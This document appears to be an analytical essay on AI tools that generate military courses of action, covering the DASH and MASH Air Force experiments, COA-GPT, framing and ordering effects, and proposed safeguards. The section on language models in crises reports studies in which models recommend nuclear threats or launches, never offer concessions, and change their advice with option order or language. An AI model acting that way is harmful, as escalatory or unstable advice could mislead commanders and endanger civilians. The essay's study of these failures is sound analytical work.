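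A list can also contain several versions of the same option. A system could get around the rule against a lone option by suggesting four ways to bomb the truck, each with a different weapon. Software in the US Air Force's DASH 2 experiment of July 2025 had a roughly similar task. It had to rank the available weapons systems for destroying a target that somebody had already identified, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Every item on such a list is an attack, which is reasonable if a commander has already properly decided to attack. But an officer who sees a long list may assume that somebody has also considered not attacking.

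An earlier system could not suggest restraint. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planning assistant that the US Army Research Laboratory built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Its instructions required it to give every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight any enemy on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. Neither command let a unit wait or withdraw. The omission did no harm in the test, a video game whose mission was to destroy all hostile forces. In a real headquarters, though, a commander reading the finished plans would not see the list of commands and might not realise that the software could only propose to attack.

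Asking for different options helps only up to a point. COA-GPT's instructions already said that each plan must differ significantly from the others. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) generated eight candidate plans for each of 50 invented scenarios. On average, only about two of the eight were "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no other candidate did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The other six made the list longer without adding a real choice. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the plans came from simple random sampling and nobody used them. The scores can also leave out a measure such as civilian harm, in which case a plan that spares civilians may look like one of the six that an officer can safely delete.

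A hypothetical calculation shows how much a missing option could matter. Let m be the share of cases in which the best option is not on the list, and let s be the share of those cases in which the user looks beyond the list and finds it. Assuming that users always choose the best option when they see it, they lose it in

m(1 − s)

of all cases. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the result is 0.18, or 18 per cent. In 100 decisions, 20 lists lack the best option, and the officer finds it in only 2 of those cases. Halving m to 0.1 would cut the loss to 9 per cent. Leaving m alone and raising s to 0.5 would cut it to 10 per cent, so an army that cannot improve the software much could gain nearly as much by getting officers to look further.

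People miss options too, so the 18 per cent is not necessarily a reason to do without the list. If officers working alone would overlook the best option in 30 per cent of cases, the list would still help them. One battle manager at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that when something needed investigating, he automatically thought of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. A list that included the satellite would provide the benefit French and Lindsay hoped for. But the battle manager also said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment, so software may offer people options they are not trained to judge.

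### Order and wording

The order of a list can affect what people choose from it, even when nobody intends it to. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied 118 races in Ohio's 1992 elections, where officials varied the order of candidates' names from place to place. The order made a detectable difference in nearly half the races, usually favouring the candidate listed first, and the average advantage was about 2.5 percentage points. The effect might be smaller for an officer choosing from a machine's list, because officers will usually know more about their options than voters know about candidates for a minor office. It might also be larger, because an officer, unlike a voter, may have reason to think that the first option is the best one.

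In DASH 2 the officers did have a reason, because the tools ranked their suggestions by how well they fitted the commander's intent and the changing situation, and often explained the ranking. This helps someone who has dozens of tasks waiting, but it brings back most of what French and Lindsay wanted to remove. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a system that would go further, comparing several plans on criteria such as their probability of success, estimated damage and reliability, and then recommending the "optimal" one. Its designers also want it to explain the comparison, so a commander could at least check which criteria determined the recommendation.

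Wording can have much larger effects than order. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the certain outcome as 200 people saved, 72 per cent chose it. When they described it as 400 people dying, only 22 per cent did. A targeting screen could accurately show the same strike as having a 90 per cent chance of harming no civilians or a 10 per cent chance of killing a family, and an officer may well react differently to the two descriptions.

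A single figure for an option's chance of success can also mislead because it depends on what the enemy does. When Vidra and colleagues let the simulated enemy choose the best of eight replies instead of making just one, the friendly side's win rate fell from 92 to 82 per cent, although its plans had not changed. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite research which found that few combat models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. They also recall King Croesus, who attacked Persia after an oracle told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did. The forecast was correct but left out the fact that mattered most to his decision, which was that the empire would be his own.

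### More options than anyone can compare

A list that gives people under stress more options could also overwhelm them. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, about 30 per cent of shoppers who stopped at a display of 6 jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those who stopped at a display of 24. Later results were much less consistent. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of having more options was close to zero, so long lists do not always make people choose badly or give up.

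Time is a more definite constraint than psychological limits. An officer who spent an hour reading one tool's 6,000 solutions from DASH 2 would have about 0.6 seconds for each. The number of possible comparisons grows faster than the list. Four options make 6 pairs, 10 make 45 and 300 make 44,850. So either software shortens the list or the officer stops reading near the top, and in both cases the ranking determines which options the officer considers.

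In an emergency, there may not be time to consider even a short list. US Army planning guidance lets a commander who has very little time order the staff to develop just one course of action. This contradicts the rule against a lone option, but a commander who asks for one plan has usually decided from experience what kind of plan it should be, while an officer who receives one recommendation from software has not made that decision.

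### How good the machine's options are

The objections so far would matter less if the software almost always found good plans. Published tests measure mostly speed and tactical quality.

| System or experiment | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT, 2024 | Plans within seconds | Several | Best version scored 3.4% below a human expert |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | AI: about 8 seconds; people: about 16 minutes | AI: 10; people: 3 | Some AI plans would not have worked |
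| DASH 3, September 2025 | AI: under a minute; people: about 19 minutes | Several | Best tool: 97% viable; people: 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | AI and people did five or six tasks in the time people needed for one | Several | Air Force still analysing the data |

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT, now mainly of historical interest, in a version of the game StarCraft II representing an attack across a river. It lost more friendly units than the human expert did, perhaps because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert could steer the units throughout. The study provides little evidence about choosing from a list, because nobody had to compare plans and pick one. Each version of the system produced five plans, which the researchers ran ten times each, and the "human feedback" consisted of the same two prepared instructions every time.

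The DASH 2 figures come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Ten plans in eight seconds is about 400 times the human rate, but Major General Robert Claude told the publication that not all of them were completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that the software's error rate was similar to people's, and that fixing one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 to more than 90 per cent. Both accounts can be true if many of the human plans were also faulty. Subtle errors are the worst kind for an officer reading the list, because a flawed plan looks just as professional as the others.

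In DASH 3, the figure was much better, at 97 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives several reasons to be careful with the comparison. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put people under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The people forgot some of this material, while the company with the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the people's overall figure, and the best officer would presumably have done better than 48 per cent. Still, commanders often face stress and unfamiliar problems in war, so this was a fair test of something that matters.

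The improvement since DASH 2 may also be smaller than it looks. Henley reports that the simulation did not fully include weather, and that human organisers announced its effects, such as a closed airfield, during the exercise, so the tools may not have had to solve the problem with sensors and weather that Claude had described. Even at 97 per cent viability, a list of ten plans would contain at least one faulty plan about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰), if the errors were independent. More importantly, all ten plans could be viable and the list could still omit the best option.

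The 2026 experiments joined more of the process together. In May, an exercise called MASH linked three kinds of tool: one identified possible targets, another matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and a third generated courses of action. A participating captain said that his team had previously needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that he wanted computers to prepare the "highest quality menu of decisions" for the right commander. Linking the tools makes the final options harder to question. If the first tool misidentifies a farmer's truck as a launcher, the last can generate ten excellent plans for dealing with a launcher, and comparing those plans would not reveal the mistake.

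The next DASH experiment, in July, tested tools meant to "generate rapid courses of action", according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's official account, Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The account gives no figures for speed or viability. Ohlund said that the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems, in which people must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. That would make future results more relevant, because the choice between striking the truck and sparing the family is a problem of this kind, which a viability score cannot settle.

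### What language models suggest in a crisis

If an option generator uses a large language model, the model's tendencies may affect which options it lists and which it puts first. Three studies from 2026 looked at these tendencies in nuclear crises, where armed forces would be least willing to let software decide but might still consult it. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and asked each to recommend an action from a fixed list. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

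The answers also depended on details a commander might not notice. Adding two sentences, one about a threat to the state's survival and one that raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, increased the share by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. The average share was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, although some of the difference may reflect the two countries' real policies.

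When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, it chose the same one in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency would be alarming in a system that makes recommendations, but it could be useful in one that generates options, since several runs would supply a more varied list. If the system runs only once, however, chance may determine whether the officer's list includes a way out of the crisis.

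A model may also neglect an option available to it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices. GPT-5.2 was also far more aggressive in games with a deadline, but those games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference.

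The language a model works in can also change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models as advisers to a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test, the prompt stayed in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Two allied headquarters could therefore use the same model on the same crisis and receive different advice because their staff speak different languages.

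These studies are stronger evidence that language models give unstable advice than that they favor escalation. Touchent deliberately used a prompt that had no moral language and in which launching always guaranteed victory, and five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. Payne's models played to win a contest, while those in the benchmark answered single questions and frequently advised against any escalation. Newer models may behave differently. None of the three studies asked a model to write a list for a person, so they don't show whether a commander would notice that the concessions were missing or at the bottom.

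### Building the commander's preferences in earlier

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that human choice at the end of the process comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving a narrow set of options. Because asking a person to approve every earlier step would be too slow, they instead want engineers to build the commander's intent, the legal limits and the acceptable risks into the software beforehand, so that these shape everything it does.

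They describe this with an analogy from signal processing. The software's behaviour, A(f), has slow and fast components, where f is the frequency of change. The slow ones include the commander's aims and government policy, and the fast ones are reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component, which gives the behaviour that actually results:

S(f) = W(f) × A(f).

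In the truck example, the slow part might be an instruction to avoid strikes near homes, while the drone could change its route quickly if the truck turned off the road. The commander would approve the weights instead of each option.

Their complaint is a good one, and it also applies to option generators. If a commander sets a high penalty for civilian harm before the software starts planning, that choice influences thousands of plans that no person will ever read. The tools in DASH 2 already did a simple version of this by ranking solutions according to the commander's intent.

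How quickly a fact changes does not indicate how important it is. Three people walking into the farmhouse is a fast, local event, and it should override almost everything else. Annett and Giordano allow the weights to depend on context, but then somebody has to specify beforehand which sudden events matter. This has the same weakness as other prior control, because the commander approves a general trade-off without seeing the family to whom the software will apply it. Annett and Giordano present no test results, so it is also unclear how closely the weights would reflect a commander's intentions.

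A force could combine preferences set in advance with options offered later. The commander could set firm limits and priorities, and an officer could then choose among plans that respect them. If the screen also listed the plans that the limits had excluded, with the reason for each, the officer could report a limit that was producing bad results.

### Software that questions or trains the commander

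In another design, the software challenges the officer's own proposal. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, a US intelligence community research programme that aims to improve analysts' arguments by evaluating and challenging their conclusions. Once an officer had decided to strike the truck, a similar tool for targeting might prompt the officer to consider when anyone last saw the cargo, what the drone would be filming if the truck were carrying furniture, and what the officer would do if the truck were impossible to hit.

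Software that asks questions instead of listing options leaves the officer to think up the options, so the officer gets practice and does not start from the machine's list. It also requires much less of the software, since a system can usefully ask about the cargo without knowing the answer. Its main weakness is that it may not widen the officer's view enough. Someone who has never heard of a suitable satellite will not think of using it because software asks for alternatives. The choice of questions can also steer people, as the study of chatbots and moral ratings found. For example, a system that always asks about the risk of striking and never about the risk of waiting in effect recommends restraint.

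The best evidence for this kind of design comes from ordinary consumer tasks. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked these versions less. Soldiers may also resent the extra step, particularly under fire, and switch off a tool that improves their decisions.

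Software can try to challenge a plan without a person, but the gain may be small. Vidra and colleagues had one set of programs propose plans and another attack them, then revised the two best plans in response to the criticism. The system chose a revised plan in 76 per cent of scenarios, but the pressure from the enemy's best reply hardly fell, and the measured change was consistent with no effect. The critics and planners used the same simplified picture of war, so both probably missed whatever it left out.

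Militaries could also use AI to train officers between operations. Experts develop good intuition through deliberate practice in settings where failure is safe and they can find out why a plan worked. Software could give an officer hundreds of invented cases involving trucks, families and intercepted calls, and show afterwards what the officer had overlooked. This would address Vallor's worry about lost practice better than an option generator does. A simulation can reveal whether the truck was carrying rockets, but somebody still has to decide whether destroying them was worth the risk to the family. Human instructors should probably lead that part of the exercise, since a program that marks such answers right or wrong would be teaching its designers' values.

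### Safeguards for an option generator

The simplest safeguard is to require the system to include on every list an option to hold fire and another to wait or gather more information, however it ranks them. The case for this rests mainly on how systems work. COA-GPT had no command for waiting, the DASH 2 tools listed only ways to attack, and Payne's models never made a concession. No experiment has yet shown that officers choose better when such options always appear, but including them adds little work because an officer can reject an unsuitable option in a second or two.

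When they have time, officers should also write down at least one option of their own before they see the list. Buçinca's experiment supports this, as does the test in which West Point cadets committed to an answer before seeing any advice and rarely switched to a wrong one. Suppose officers working alone miss the best option in 30 per cent of cases and the software misses it in 20 per cent. If their failures are independent, both miss it in only 6 per cent (0.3 × 0.2). The real figure would be higher, because an officer and a system that rely on the same outdated file will tend to miss the same things.

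The list should be short and unranked, with its order varied at random. The Ohio elections support varying the order, and Vidra and colleagues give some reason to remove plans that are worse than another plan in every respect. A separate team should regularly check a sample of the plans the software removed, since the most important consideration may be one that nobody scored. But a good ranking saves time, which a ship with a minute to respond to a missile may need. A recommendation labelled as one is then better than a list the officer has no time to read.

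Each option should also state both the chance that nobody dies and the chance that somebody does. Tversky and Kahneman's result is a strong reason not to let the software's designers choose between the two wordings, though showing both may not completely remove the effect. For systems built on language models, testers should repeat the same request, reorder the answers and change the language, as Jensen and colleagues and Touchent did, and the officer should be told if the options change when the facts have not.

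Finally, every list needs a "none of these" option. Jensen and colleagues added one to a sample of their prompts, and the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In arms control, where the only choices had been to cooperate or refuse, the models that rejected both always proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The option alone is not enough, because officers may be less ready than a language model to reject a list, particularly when a superior is waiting.

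A force could estimate s by removing the best option from some lists during exercises. A panel of experienced officers would first have to agree which option was best, and that would be easier for aircraft routes than for a strike beside a farmhouse. If the officers being tested found the missing option in 10 of 100 such lists, the true value would probably be between about 5 and 18 per cent. The force could then repeat the exercise with officers who write down their own option before seeing the list, and check whether the figure rises.
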